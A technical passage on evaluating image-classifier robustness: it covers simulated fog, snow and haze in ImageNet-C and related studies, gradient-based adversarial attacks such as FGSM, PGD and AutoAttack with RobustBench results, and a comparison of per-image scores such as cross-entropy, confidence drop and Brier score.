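The second form uses the haze model, but with the same transmission everywhere and a cloud texture instead of a uniform airlight. A dog in the foreground and the hills behind it lose the same share of their contrast. The fog brightens some areas and darkens others. At level 1, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.84 where the texture is 1 and 0.24 where it is 0. The fog is thicker in images without bright pixels, since $t$ at level 1 is 0.40 if the brightest value is 1 and 0.25 if it is 0.5.

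The table lists the settings for each level, with $t$ calculated for a brightest value of 1. The last two columns show the accuracy Ford and colleagues measured for an Inception v3 network on images with fog added in memory and on the published JPEG files. The network scored 75.9% on clean images.

| Level | Cloud weight $c$ | Transmission $t$ | Offsets shrink at each step by | Accuracy, in memory | Accuracy, JPEG files |
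|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 67.3% | 61.3% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 4.0 | 63.8% | 56.5% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 2.9 | 59.5% | 51.2% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 2.3 | 58.1% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 51.0% | 42.9% |

The mildest fog removes 60% of the contrast but lowers the network's accuracy by less than 9 percentage points on images held in memory. Levels 3 and 4 have the same transmission and differ only in fine texture. Level 4 has more of it because its random offsets shrink more slowly, which lowers accuracy by just 1.4 points.

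The same severity level represents different fog strengths in different data sets. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, such as those in CIFAR-10, the code uses cloud weights from 0.2 to 1.5. The most severe fog for small images therefore has the same transmission as the mildest fog for large ones.

### The snow procedure in ImageNet-C

Snow takes more steps than fog, and YAMLE's code has seven settings for each level:

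1. Draw a random value for every pixel from a normal distribution. This makes a single grey layer the size of the image.
2. Enlarge the middle of the layer so that single pixels grow into flakes.
3. Set every value below a threshold to 0, which leaves separate flakes on a black background.
4. Blur the layer along a random, roughly downward direction, so that the flakes become streaks.
5. Whiten the scene. For each pixel, compute 1.5 times its grey value plus 0.5, or keep the original value if that is higher. Then mix the result with the original image.
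6. Add the streaks, add them again after turning the layer by 180 degrees, and clip the sum to the range from 0 to 1.

| Level | Mean and standard deviation of the layer | Enlargement | Threshold | Blur radius and width | Weight of the original image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 10, 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.3 | 2 | 0.50 | 12, 4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.55, 0.3 | 4 | 0.90 | 12, 8 | 0.70 |
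| 4 | 0.55, 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 12, 8 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.55, 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 12, 12 | 0.55 |

The snow levels differ in several properties, and not all of them increase steadily. The flakes are largest at level 4. At level 5 they are smaller, but the streaks are longer and the scene is whiter. Before enlargement, about 9% of the random values exceed the threshold at level 1, 16% at level 2 and 12% at level 3. Level 3 therefore starts with fewer flakes than level 2, but they are brighter.

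Snow also destroys detail differently from haze. At level 5, whitening moves grey pixels of 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.47 and 0.96, which raises the contrast between them from 0.40 to 0.49. But it turns every grey pixel above 0.63 completely white, even before the streaks are added, so pale objects such as sheep or white cars lose their detail first. In haze, the loss of contrast depends on an object's distance, not its brightness.

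Better networks have improved more on fog than on snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50 makes 66% as many errors under fog as AlexNet, a deep network from 2012, and 78% as many under snow. For VGG-11, which predates ResNet-50, the figures are 84% and 92%.

### Accuracy on hazy images

Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?*, applied the physical haze model to Caltech-256, a collection of 30,607 photographs in 257 classes. They used an algorithm to estimate the depth of each scene from the photograph, normalised the depths, and made six versions of the data set, with β from 0 (clear) to 5. If the farthest point in a scene has a depth of 1, it keeps 37% of its contrast at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5.

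They trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 60 images per class and tested them on 15,187 images at each haze level. They also tried eight haze-removal methods, which attempt to restore the clear image before classification. The results for AlexNet at β = 5 were:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 71.7% |
| Clear | Hazy | 21.7% |
| Clear | Hazy, after the best removal method | 42.5% |
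| Hazy | Hazy | 51.9% |

Pei and colleagues conclude that haze removal helps little and sometimes lowers accuracy. This conclusion applies to classifiers trained for the conditions they face. Accuracy was about the same whether training and test images were all hazy or had all gone through haze removal. The researchers suggest this is because removal adds no new information to the image. Haze removal did help a classifier trained only on clear images, which recovered about two fifths of the accuracy it had lost. Perturbation loss is usually measured on classifiers of this kind, so a tester should state whether the system includes a haze-removal step.

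Restored images that looked better were not easier to classify. Pei and colleagues ranked the eight methods by accuracy and by two standard measures of image quality, PSNR and SSIM, which compare a restored image with the clear original. Across the five haze levels, the rank correlations between accuracy and image quality ranged from −0.52 to 0.69, and with only eight methods, none is clearly different from zero. Pei and colleagues also selected 1,285 restored images that looked good and 1,285 that looked poor, and VGG-16 classified both groups about equally well.

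To check their findings on real haze, they collected 4,610 hazy and 3,000 clear photographs of the same 20 classes from the internet. Haze removal again brought no clear benefit to classifiers trained on similar images. The two collections show different scenes, so a difference in accuracy between them does not measure the effect of haze alone. Li and colleagues point out that it is generally impossible to photograph the same scene with and without haze while everything else stays the same. Simulation avoids this problem, which is a good reason to use it despite its faults.

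### Haze from measured and predicted depth

A pair of cameras gives depth more directly, because nearby objects shift more between the two pictures than distant ones. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, used such stereo images to render haze when testing person detectors. Performance sometimes dropped sharply after changes that a human could barely see. In the worst examples for one detector, finding the person under moderate haze or blur meant accepting 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms per image.

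Pezzementi and colleagues also found that robustness to simpler perturbations could sometimes predict robustness to the depth-based ones. This would be useful for the many data sets without stereo images, but the two kinds of haze are still not interchangeable.

In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) added depth-based fog to ImageNet images. The fog, one of their 20 corruptions, follows the standard haze model, with depths predicted by the neural network MiDaS. They set the fog's five severity levels so that each changes the images about as much, measured by SSIM, as the same level of ImageNet-C fog.

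To see how much the predicted depths matter, Kar and colleagues made 1,280 corrupted images of indoor scenes, once with true depths and once with predicted ones. A test network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. This supports using predicted depth, but the network estimated surface orientation and did not classify images. They also found a strong correlation between their simulated focus blur and output from professional image-editing software, but made no such comparison for fog.

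On ImageNet, models ranked similarly overall on the 2D and 3D corruptions, with some exceptions. For example, the training method ANT beat another, AugMix, on ImageNet-C, but the two performed about equally on the 3D set. These scores combine several corruptions, so they do not isolate the effect of adding depth to fog.

The distinction probably matters most for close-up photographs. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, a bird 2 metres from the camera keeps 96% of its contrast, while trees 100 metres behind it keep about 13%. A classifier would probably still recognise the bird, and might do better because the background is less distracting. ImageNet-C fog at level 1 would leave both with 40% of their contrast. A high loss under the simulated fog is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier would perform on close-up photographs in real fog of this density.

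### Common problems with simulated weather

If a depth estimate doubles every distance, the effect is the same as doubling β, and the haze is too strong but still plausible. Errors in the shape of the scene are worse, because no real haze could produce the resulting image. *FogGuard* (2024), a paper on detecting objects in fog, describes earlier methods that assume depth is greatest at the centre of the image and decreases towards the edges. That assumption may suit a straight road, but it puts haze over a face in the middle of a portrait and leaves the wall behind it clear.

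The sky often causes trouble even with laser measurements, because it doesn't reflect the laser. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that filling the gaps in laser data gave the sky physically unreasonable depths. A network that estimates depth from a single image placed the sky between 2,224 and 10,000 metres away. At a visibility of 150 metres, transmission is practically zero at either distance, so the exact value doesn't matter. Single-image estimates are less dependable for nearer objects. *SynFog* (2024) calls their accuracy "still unsatisfactory", since many different scenes could produce the same picture.

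Dense haze or snow can hide the object and make its label doubtful. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering a model's internal representations, leaves out severity level 5 of ImageNet-C because the object is often no longer visible. When no object is visible, a classifier should spread its probability evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 6.9. If 5% of the images have no visible object, they add 0.35 to the perturbation loss, and an overconfident classifier would have an even higher loss.

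Hasan and Peng (2026) address this problem in *CrowdCC*, a benchmark for models that count people in crowds. For seven of their 23 corruptions, such as cropping and foreground objects, they remove hidden people from the correct count. They leave the count unchanged under snow and haze, but sample images are reviewed to check that the counted people are still visible. The same check would work for a classification test, and it should be done before anyone sees the models' results.

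Programs that simulate snow can change an image in quite different ways. The ImageNet-C procedure whitens the scene and can increase contrast between dark and medium greys. *RESBev* (2026), a paper on camera systems for cars, adds snowflakes and reduces contrast everywhere. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) adds flakes with albumentations, an image-processing library, and then removes 70% of the colour. Scores from these three versions are not comparable, even if each has a level called "moderate".

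Research communities also differ in how they use the word "fog", according to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026). Robustness researchers use fog to stress-test models, image quality researchers use it to study what people see, and researchers who work on driving and aerial images simulate its physics. Each community has its own severity scale.

Implementations of the same procedure can also differ. YAMLE replaces the original motion blur with its own version, so its snow streaks may not match those in the published files. Its fog function accepts only images whose side is a power of two, so it runs at 256 pixels but stops with an error at 224, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers. A test report should therefore name the software and its version, list the settings, and show a few sample images.

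Storing foggy images as JPEGs lowered the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' ordinary network by 6 to 8 points at every fog level. At level 1, this network was more accurate than their noise-trained network on images kept in memory (67.3% against 65.1%) but less accurate on the JPEGs (61.3% against 62.9%). At level 5, its lead shrank from 11.4 points in memory to 2.5 on the JPEGs. They did not test snow in memory. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the in-memory and stored versions of both snow and fog as separate corruptions, so readers can see the effect of compression.

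### Simulated and photographed weather

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, studied how real simulated weather looks. They took 40 clear driving photographs and added fog, snow, rain and darkness with two rule-based libraries, imgaug and albumentations, and with four generative AI models. Three AI models then judged whether each result showed the weather convincingly and kept the rest of the scene intact. The table gives the share of positive judgements:

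| Source of the image | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| albumentations | 64.2% | 3.3% |
| Qwen Image Edit Plus (generative) | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Real photographs | 99.2% | 91.7% |

The judges saw each edited image next to its original but saw each real photograph by itself, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The judges also agreed only moderately with one another, and Ruck and colleagues did not check their judgments against human opinion. The gap for snow is still too large for these weaknesses to explain.

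Generative models may change the content of a picture, which is a drawback for measuring perturbation loss. If a model redraws a traffic sign while adding snow, for example, the original label may be wrong. About two thirds of the rejections for Qwen were for altered content alone, while 97.5% of those for imgaug were for an unrealistic appearance alone.

Realistic appearance is not strictly necessary, as long as simulated weather ranks models in the same order as real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this with segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. All the models had learned from clear street scenes. Agnihotri and colleagues measured their performance on the same kind of scenes with ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3, and on driving photographs taken in real bad weather.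 They then calculated the correlation between the two results across models:

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |

Simulated snow predicted results in real snow well, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a human observer. Simulated fog predicted results in real fog poorly, and even frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice crystals laid over the image, did better. Together with the findings of Ruck and colleagues, this suggests that how realistic a simulation looks is a poor guide to whether it is useful for testing. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different software to simulate snow and fog.

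One plausible reason for the weak result is that ImageNet-C fog does not vary with depth. Objects in street scenes can be a few metres or hundreds of metres away, and real fog obscures the distant ones much more. Agnihotri and colleagues did not test depth-based fog, which would be the obvious next experiment.

The high correlation for snow also needs some caution. Models that are better overall tend to do well on both simulated and real images, which raises the correlation even if the simulation captures nothing specific to snow. A correlation also measures how results vary together across models, not how large the loss is. If every model lost twice as much in real snow as in simulated snow, the correlation would still be perfect.

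Hasan and Peng tried to make the strength of their simulated snow more realistic by choosing settings that keep brightness and colour within the range of real snow photographs. This makes the snow more plausible, but the models would have to be tested on labelled photographs of real snow to find out whether it harms them as much. Their simulated haze, which uses depth, was the third most harmful of the 23 corruptions and raised the counting error by 84% on average.

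## Loss under adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbation loss, as defined earlier, averages the highest loss that any change within the budget ε can produce for each image. For a single image $x$, this adversarial loss is

$$\ell_\varepsilon(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta)$$

The altered pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.

The maximum loss cannot fall as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change. If the measured loss falls at a larger budget, the attack is too weak. If every pixel value may change by 0.5, an attacker can turn all images into the same uniform grey, so a classifier with ten equally common classes can be right at most 10% of the time. Accuracy well above 10% at this budget also means that the attack is too weak.

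### The first-order approximation

For a small budget, the gradient of the loss predicts the increase. With $g$ again standing for the gradient with respect to the pixel values,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose each pixel value may change by at most ε, which is a budget in the $L_\infty$ norm. The attacker can then maximise each term of the sum separately. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = +\varepsilon$, and where it is negative, the best choice is $-\varepsilon$. Either way the term equals $\varepsilon|g_i|$, so

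$$\ell_\varepsilon(x) \approx \ell(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

For an image with 150,528 pixel values and an average absolute gradient of 0.001 per value, the predicted loss increase at ε = 4/255 is 2.4. If all gradient entries have the same size, the first-order effect of Gaussian noise with σ = 4/255 has mean zero and a standard deviation of only 0.006.

The formula is different for other norms. The $L_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the change, and the predicted increase in loss is ε times the length of the gradient. The $L_1$ norm limits the sum of all absolute changes. The predicted increase is then largest when the attacker changes only the most sensitive pixel value, and it equals ε times the largest absolute entry of the gradient.

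A two-class linear model shows how far to trust the approximation. In this model, an $L_\infty$ attack of size $\epsilon$ lowers the correct class's lead by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

| Clean lead | Lead lost to the attack | Approximate loss increase | Exact loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.48 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.0005 | 2.13 |

As with the noise approximation, the loss is almost flat around a very confident prediction, so the estimate in the last row misses nearly all of the increase in loss. A small gradient on clean images is therefore poor evidence that the adversarial loss is small.

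### Two gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the direction from this derivation and measures the loss instead of predicting it:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

FGSM needs only one gradient per image. In the linear model it finds the true maximum loss, even in the last row of the table, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a deep network, the signs can change between the original image and the end of the step, so FGSM may miss the maximum.

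Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps. Despite its name, it climbs the loss when the aim is to maximise it:

1. Start at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any pixel value that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and clip the image to the range from 0 to 1.
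4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the image with the highest loss.
5. If time allows, repeat the search from other random starts and keep the worst result for each image.

The number and size of the steps have to suit the perturbation budget ε. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value may need to change by 16/255 to get from one limit to the other. Ten steps of 2/255 are enough, but ten steps of 0.5/255 could not move the pixel from its original value to either limit.

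*AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compared FGSM, which takes one step, with a ten-step iterated version on four ImageNet classifiers at ε = 10/255. FGSM fooled the classifiers on between 79% and 94% of the images, depending on the classifier, while the iterated version fooled them on between 98% and 100%. On Inception v3, FGSM failed on 20.8% of the images and the iterated attack on only 1.6%. Testing that network with FGSM alone would have greatly overstated its robustness.

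### Why the measured loss is a lower bound

An attack yields the loss at one allowed perturbation, which cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. The measured adversarial loss is therefore a lower bound on the true loss, and the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true accuracy. Sampling error under Gaussian noise can be in either direction and shrinks with more images, but a weak attack gives a loss that is too low however many images are tested. A confidence interval over test images does not account for this error.

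Computing the exact worst case is rarely feasible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2021) that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change a label, but they often underestimate robustness by a wide margin. Occasionally this bound is close to the upper bound given by attacks. RobustBench's public leaderboard of robust classifiers lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven accuracy of 32.24% and a measured accuracy under attack of 32.64%, though its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

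Gradients can also be useless to the attacker while the classifier remains easy to fool. Suppose the correct class's logit is 2 above the next highest, and all the logits are then multiplied by 100. Every predicted label stays the same, so the same perturbations cause errors. But the gap is now 200, and the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds $e^{-200}$ to zero. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so FGSM and PGD don't move from their starting points.

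Defences can have the same effect less obviously. Rounding the input makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, random layers make it noisy, and an optimisation loop inside the classifier makes it very slow to compute. Croce and colleagues exclude all three kinds from the leaderboard because no standard attack can reliably measure their robustness. They accept leaving out some defences that may be good so that the leaderboard's numbers are trustworthy.

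### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

The standard remedy for weak attacks is to run a fixed group of strong ones. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which consists of four attacks in sequence:

- PGD with automatic step sizes, maximising the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss based on ratios of logit differences, which does not change if someone multiplies all the logits by a constant;
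- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label;
- Square Attack, which searches using only the classifier's outputs, without gradients.

Each attack after the first runs only on images where the earlier attacks failed. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly after all four attacks. The $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar data set with 100 classes), and 4/255 for ImageNet.

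The table lists the highest robust accuracies on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards as of April 2026, along with those of two older CIFAR-10 networks for comparison. Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images.

| Data set and network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leading network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, leading network | 75.22% | 42.66% |
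| CIFAR-10, adversarial training from 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |

Both leading networks were trained partly on synthetic images, 300 million for CIFAR-10 and 50 million for CIFAR-100. Small changes still make the CIFAR-10 leader misclassify about a fifth of the test images it otherwise gets right.

AutoAttack's result is an upper bound on accuracy under attack, and RobustBench records a lower figure when a tailored attack finds one. This decided first place on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse, a network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals, kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than the current leader's. Its accuracy fell to 73.10% when the attack computed gradients through a smoother substitute for the suppressing component. Another network, which adds a component to an existing robust model, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers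 reused adversarial images made for the original model.

The largest correction was for a network with an unusual activation function, whose developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.4%. A tester might have noticed the problem because Square Attack had already fooled the network on many images where the gradient attacks failed, which should not happen if the gradients are informative. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks.

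### Highest loss or any error

RobustBench scores accuracy, so AutoAttack only has to find some error. Perturbation loss requires the highest loss, which may be at a different perturbation. Suppose a two-class classifier is tested on two images, and the budget lets an attacker lower the correct class's lead by up to 5:

| Image | Clean lead | Loss, error-seeking attack | Loss, loss-maximising attack |
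|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| Second | 6 | 0.002 | 0.31 |
| Average | | 0.35 | 1.68 |

On the first image, the error-seeking attack stops just past the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of about 0.5. It cannot cause an error on the second image, so it returns that image unchanged. Accuracy is 50% under both attacks, but the average loss is nearly five times as high under the loss-maximising attack.

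With more than two classes, an attack that maximises loss can also miss errors. Suppose the budget allows only two altered versions of a truck image. In the first, the probabilities of truck, car and ship are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so the label is still correct and the loss is 1.08. In the second, they are 0.48, 0.52 and 0, so the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.73. Maximising the loss selects the first version and misses the error. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct label and a loss above 6.9 guarantees a wrong one, but at losses in between the label can be either correct or wrong.

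The average cross-entropy on AutoAttack's images is not a good estimate of adversarial loss. To estimate the loss, a tester should run PGD on the cross-entropy for the full number of steps on every image, including those the classifier already gets wrong, and keep the highest cross-entropy for each image. AutoAttack can be used separately to measure adversarial accuracy.

### Fog, snow and warping optimised against the classifier

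An attacker need not be limited to small pixel changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned several image distortions into attacks by letting PGD choose values that a simulator would normally draw at random:

- For fog, PGD sets the values in the diamond-square algorithm, which generates the cloud texture.
- For snow, it sets the brightness of each flake.
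- For elastic distortion, it sets how far each part of the image moves, with smoothing so that the picture warps instead of breaking up.
- For JPEG distortion, it alters the numbers that encode the compressed image.

The budget limits these settings rather than the pixel changes, so its value means something different for each attack. The fog budgets range from 128 to 8,192 and the snow budgets from 0.062 to 8.

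To put the results on a comparable footing, Kang and colleagues divide a model's accuracy by that of models trained on the same distortion. Their score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), covers six budgets $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$ for each attack $A$:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A, f) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,f)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

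Here Acc is the accuracy of the classifier $f$ under attack, and ATA is the best accuracy they could reach by adversarial training against that attack. The table gives the ATA values, in percent, for a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Attack | $\varepsilon_1$ | $\varepsilon_2$ | $\varepsilon_3$ | $\varepsilon_4$ | $\varepsilon_5$ | $\varepsilon_6$ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 60.5 |
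| Snow | 84.0 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 41.2 | 68.2 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 74.9 |

A classifier with a mean accuracy of 30% would score 50 against $L_\infty$ attacks, 44 against snow and 40 against fog. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) explains that a score near 100 means the classifier does about as well as one whose designers knew the attack in advance.

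Kang and colleagues chose the smallest budget so that a model trained against it loses little accuracy. They raised the largest budget until accuracy fell below 25% even for models trained against it, or until people could no longer recognise the images. Calibrating on trained models matters because an attack on an ordinary model usually succeeds with a small budget.

They tested 87 adversarially trained models against 87 combinations of attack and budget. Robustness to one distortion often transferred poorly to others. No model scored well against fog unless it had trained on fog, for example. The scores below show how much transfer depends on the distortion:

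| Training attack | Training budget | UAR against the training attack | UAR against $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 2 | 68 | 37 |
| Elastic | 4 | 81 | 36 |
| Elastic | 8 | 91 | 31 |
| $L_1$ | 76,500 | 70 | 50 |
| $L_1$ | 153,000 | 81 | 54 |
| $L_1$ | 306,000 | 87 | 59 |

Stronger $L_1$ training also improved robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks, while stronger elastic training reduced it. Earlier that year, the same group had reported in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) that training against large elastic distortions generally raised accuracy under such distortions but lowered it under all four other types of attack.

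A narrow range of budgets can hide these effects or even reverse them. For instance, training against $L_\infty$ attacks first raised accuracy under $L_1$ attacks and then lowered it as the training budget grew. This is partly because training against strong attacks reduces accuracy on unaltered images. That loss puts the model at a disadvantage under every distortion, and the robustness it gains may not make up for it.

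Training on two distortions at once did not solve the problem. When Kang and colleagues combined strong $L_\infty$ and elastic attacks in training, one model had an accuracy of about 90% on training images under both attacks. On images it had not seen, its accuracy was 35% under $L_\infty$ attacks and 74% under elastic attacks. A second run that differed only in its random seed gave 47% and 44%.

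Scores against the three $L_p$ attacks ($L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$) were strongly correlated across models, so testing all three adds little information. More surprisingly, scores against fog, snow and Gabor noise (a pattern of stripes) were also strongly correlated with one another. A test set that includes both optimised fog and optimised snow may therefore measure much the same weakness twice.

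The accuracies in this study are also upper bounds, and some are probably loose. Kang and colleagues were not confident that PGD comes close to the worst case for elastic distortion, fog, snow or Gabor noise. Their attacks also targeted one randomly chosen wrong class per image, which is harder than causing any error, as the panda photograph in the noise experiments showed. Using 50 steps instead of 200 barely changed the results, but this is only mildly reassuring. Kang and colleagues mention a model from another study that seemed robust to $L_2$ attacks until its testers used a million steps. If stronger attacks had a similar effect here, robustness would transfer even less than the scores indicate.

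### Random and worst-case weather

Kang and colleagues also tested their models on the non-adversarial corruptions in ImageNet-C. Adversarial training with small budgets generally raised accuracy on these corruptions, but large budgets often lowered it. Training against stronger JPEG attacks made models more robust to those attacks but less accurate on ordinary JPEG compression, though they were still more accurate on it than models without adversarial training.

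A 2023 rewrite of the paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, first posted in 2019), makes the comparison more direct. It has 19 attacks, each of which a tester can run with or without optimisation. Accuracy on the unoptimised versions correlated with accuracy on ImageNet-C. The optimised versions gave a pattern closer to that of $L_p$ attacks, and much lower accuracies. The table shows accuracy on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes at the medium budget for snow and elastic distortion:

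| Network | Clean | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | Optimised snow | Optimised elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, $L_\infty$ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 15.6% | 11.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 39.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, $L_\infty$ training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 30.2% | 23.8% |

ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of clean images correctly, but almost none with optimised snow. Adversarial training against pixel changes makes it more robust to both snow and elastic distortion. The two ConvNeXt networks, which are newer and more accurate, rank in opposite orders under the two distortions, so neither distortion can replace the other as a test of robustness. These two networks differ in size and design as well as in training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

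For haze, the result depends heavily on what the attacker can adjust. Gao and colleagues used the standard haze model with depths predicted by MiDaS. One version of their attack chose a single airlight and a single density β for the whole image, while the other let both parameters vary smoothly across it. Both versions started from an airlight of 0.9 and a β of 0.1 and took ten steps of 0.01, so neither parameter could change by more than 0.1.

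On ImageNet, the uniform haze fooled the four classifiers on 3% to 9% of images, while the varying haze fooled them on 96% to 100%. The attacker's freedom to arrange the haze matters more here than the haze's overall strength. Real haze can also be patchy, but perhaps in patterns less useful to an attacker. Gao and colleagues judged that their images looked natural, based on visual inspection and an automatic quality score that they admit is imperfect. Varying haze made for one network also fooled the other three on 20% to 46% of images.

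In *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness*, Wang, Ba and colleagues (2022) used physics simulators of rain and snow to compare robust training methods on two street-view image datasets. They argue that earlier evaluations were too optimistic. Some used random weather, which reveals little about the worst case. Others tested on adversarial images from the same generative models that produced the training images, which favours the method being tested.

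"Snow loss" can mean the average loss over random snowfalls or the loss under the most harmful snowfall an attack could find. With the same simulator and the same limits, the true worst case is at least as high as the average. This ordering isn't guaranteed between ImageNet-C snow and the optimised snow of Kang and colleagues, because the two procedures differ. Testers should report whether the weather is random or optimised, which settings the attack could change, and by how much. For ResNet-50 in the haze experiment, allowing the haze to vary across the image raised the attack's success rate from 5% to 99%.

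## Loss, confidence drop or error rate: what to record for each image

The tester has to choose which score to record for each perturbed image. Robustness benchmarks mostly count wrong labels, the fortiss metric measures lost confidence, and PGD usually maximises cross-entropy. A classifier can look robust under one score and fragile under another, and some scores change even when every predicted label stays the same.

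### Seven candidate scores

In the table, $p$ stands for the classifier's probabilities on the clean image and $q$ for its probabilities on the perturbed image. There are $K$ classes, and the correct one is $y$. The classifier predicts class $a$ on the clean image and class $b$ on the perturbed one.

| Score | Formula | Range | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | $-\ln q_y$ | 0 to ∞ | The clean result, and which wrong classes gain probability |
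| Loss increase | $\ln p_y - \ln q_y$ | −∞ to ∞ | How high the loss already was |
| Confidence drop, correct class | $p_y - q_y$ | −1 to 1 | Whether the predicted label changed |
| Confidence drop, originally predicted class | $p_a - q_a$ | $-(1-1/K)$ to 1 | The correct label |
| Error | 1 if $b \ne y$, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | Confidence, and the clean result |
| Changed prediction | 1 if $b \ne a$, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | Confidence, and the correct label |
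| Brier score | $(1-q_y)^2 + \sum_{k \ne y} q_k^2$ | 0 to 2 | The clean result, and most differences between tiny probabilities |

The two confidence drops are equal when the classifier is right on the clean image, but they can have opposite signs when it is wrong. Suppose it gives a clean photograph of a truck a probability of 0.10 for truck and 0.90 for car, and noise changes these to 0.45 and 0.55. The drop for the originally predicted class is 0.35, which suggests that the noise did harm. But the drop for the correct class is −0.35, because the probability of truck rose, and the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.80. The drop for the originally predicted class is useful mainly because it needs no labels, so a tester can compute it on any collection of photographs.

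Confidence drop also gives the same value to falls of equal size, whatever the starting confidence. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 and a fall from 0.31 to 0.01 both count as 0.30, but the loss rises by 0.41 in the first case and 3.43 in the second.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer, which gives 1 to the correct class and 0 to the rest. Like cross-entropy, it penalizes confident mistakes, but only up to a limit. With two classes, lowering the correct class's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the Brier score from 1.96 to 2.00, while cross-entropy doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Some papers divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so readers should check which version a paper uses before comparing figures. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) includes this division in its formula but reports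 a median of 0.733 on corrupted ImageNet images. With 1,000 classes, the divided score could not exceed 0.002, so the reported figures must be undivided.

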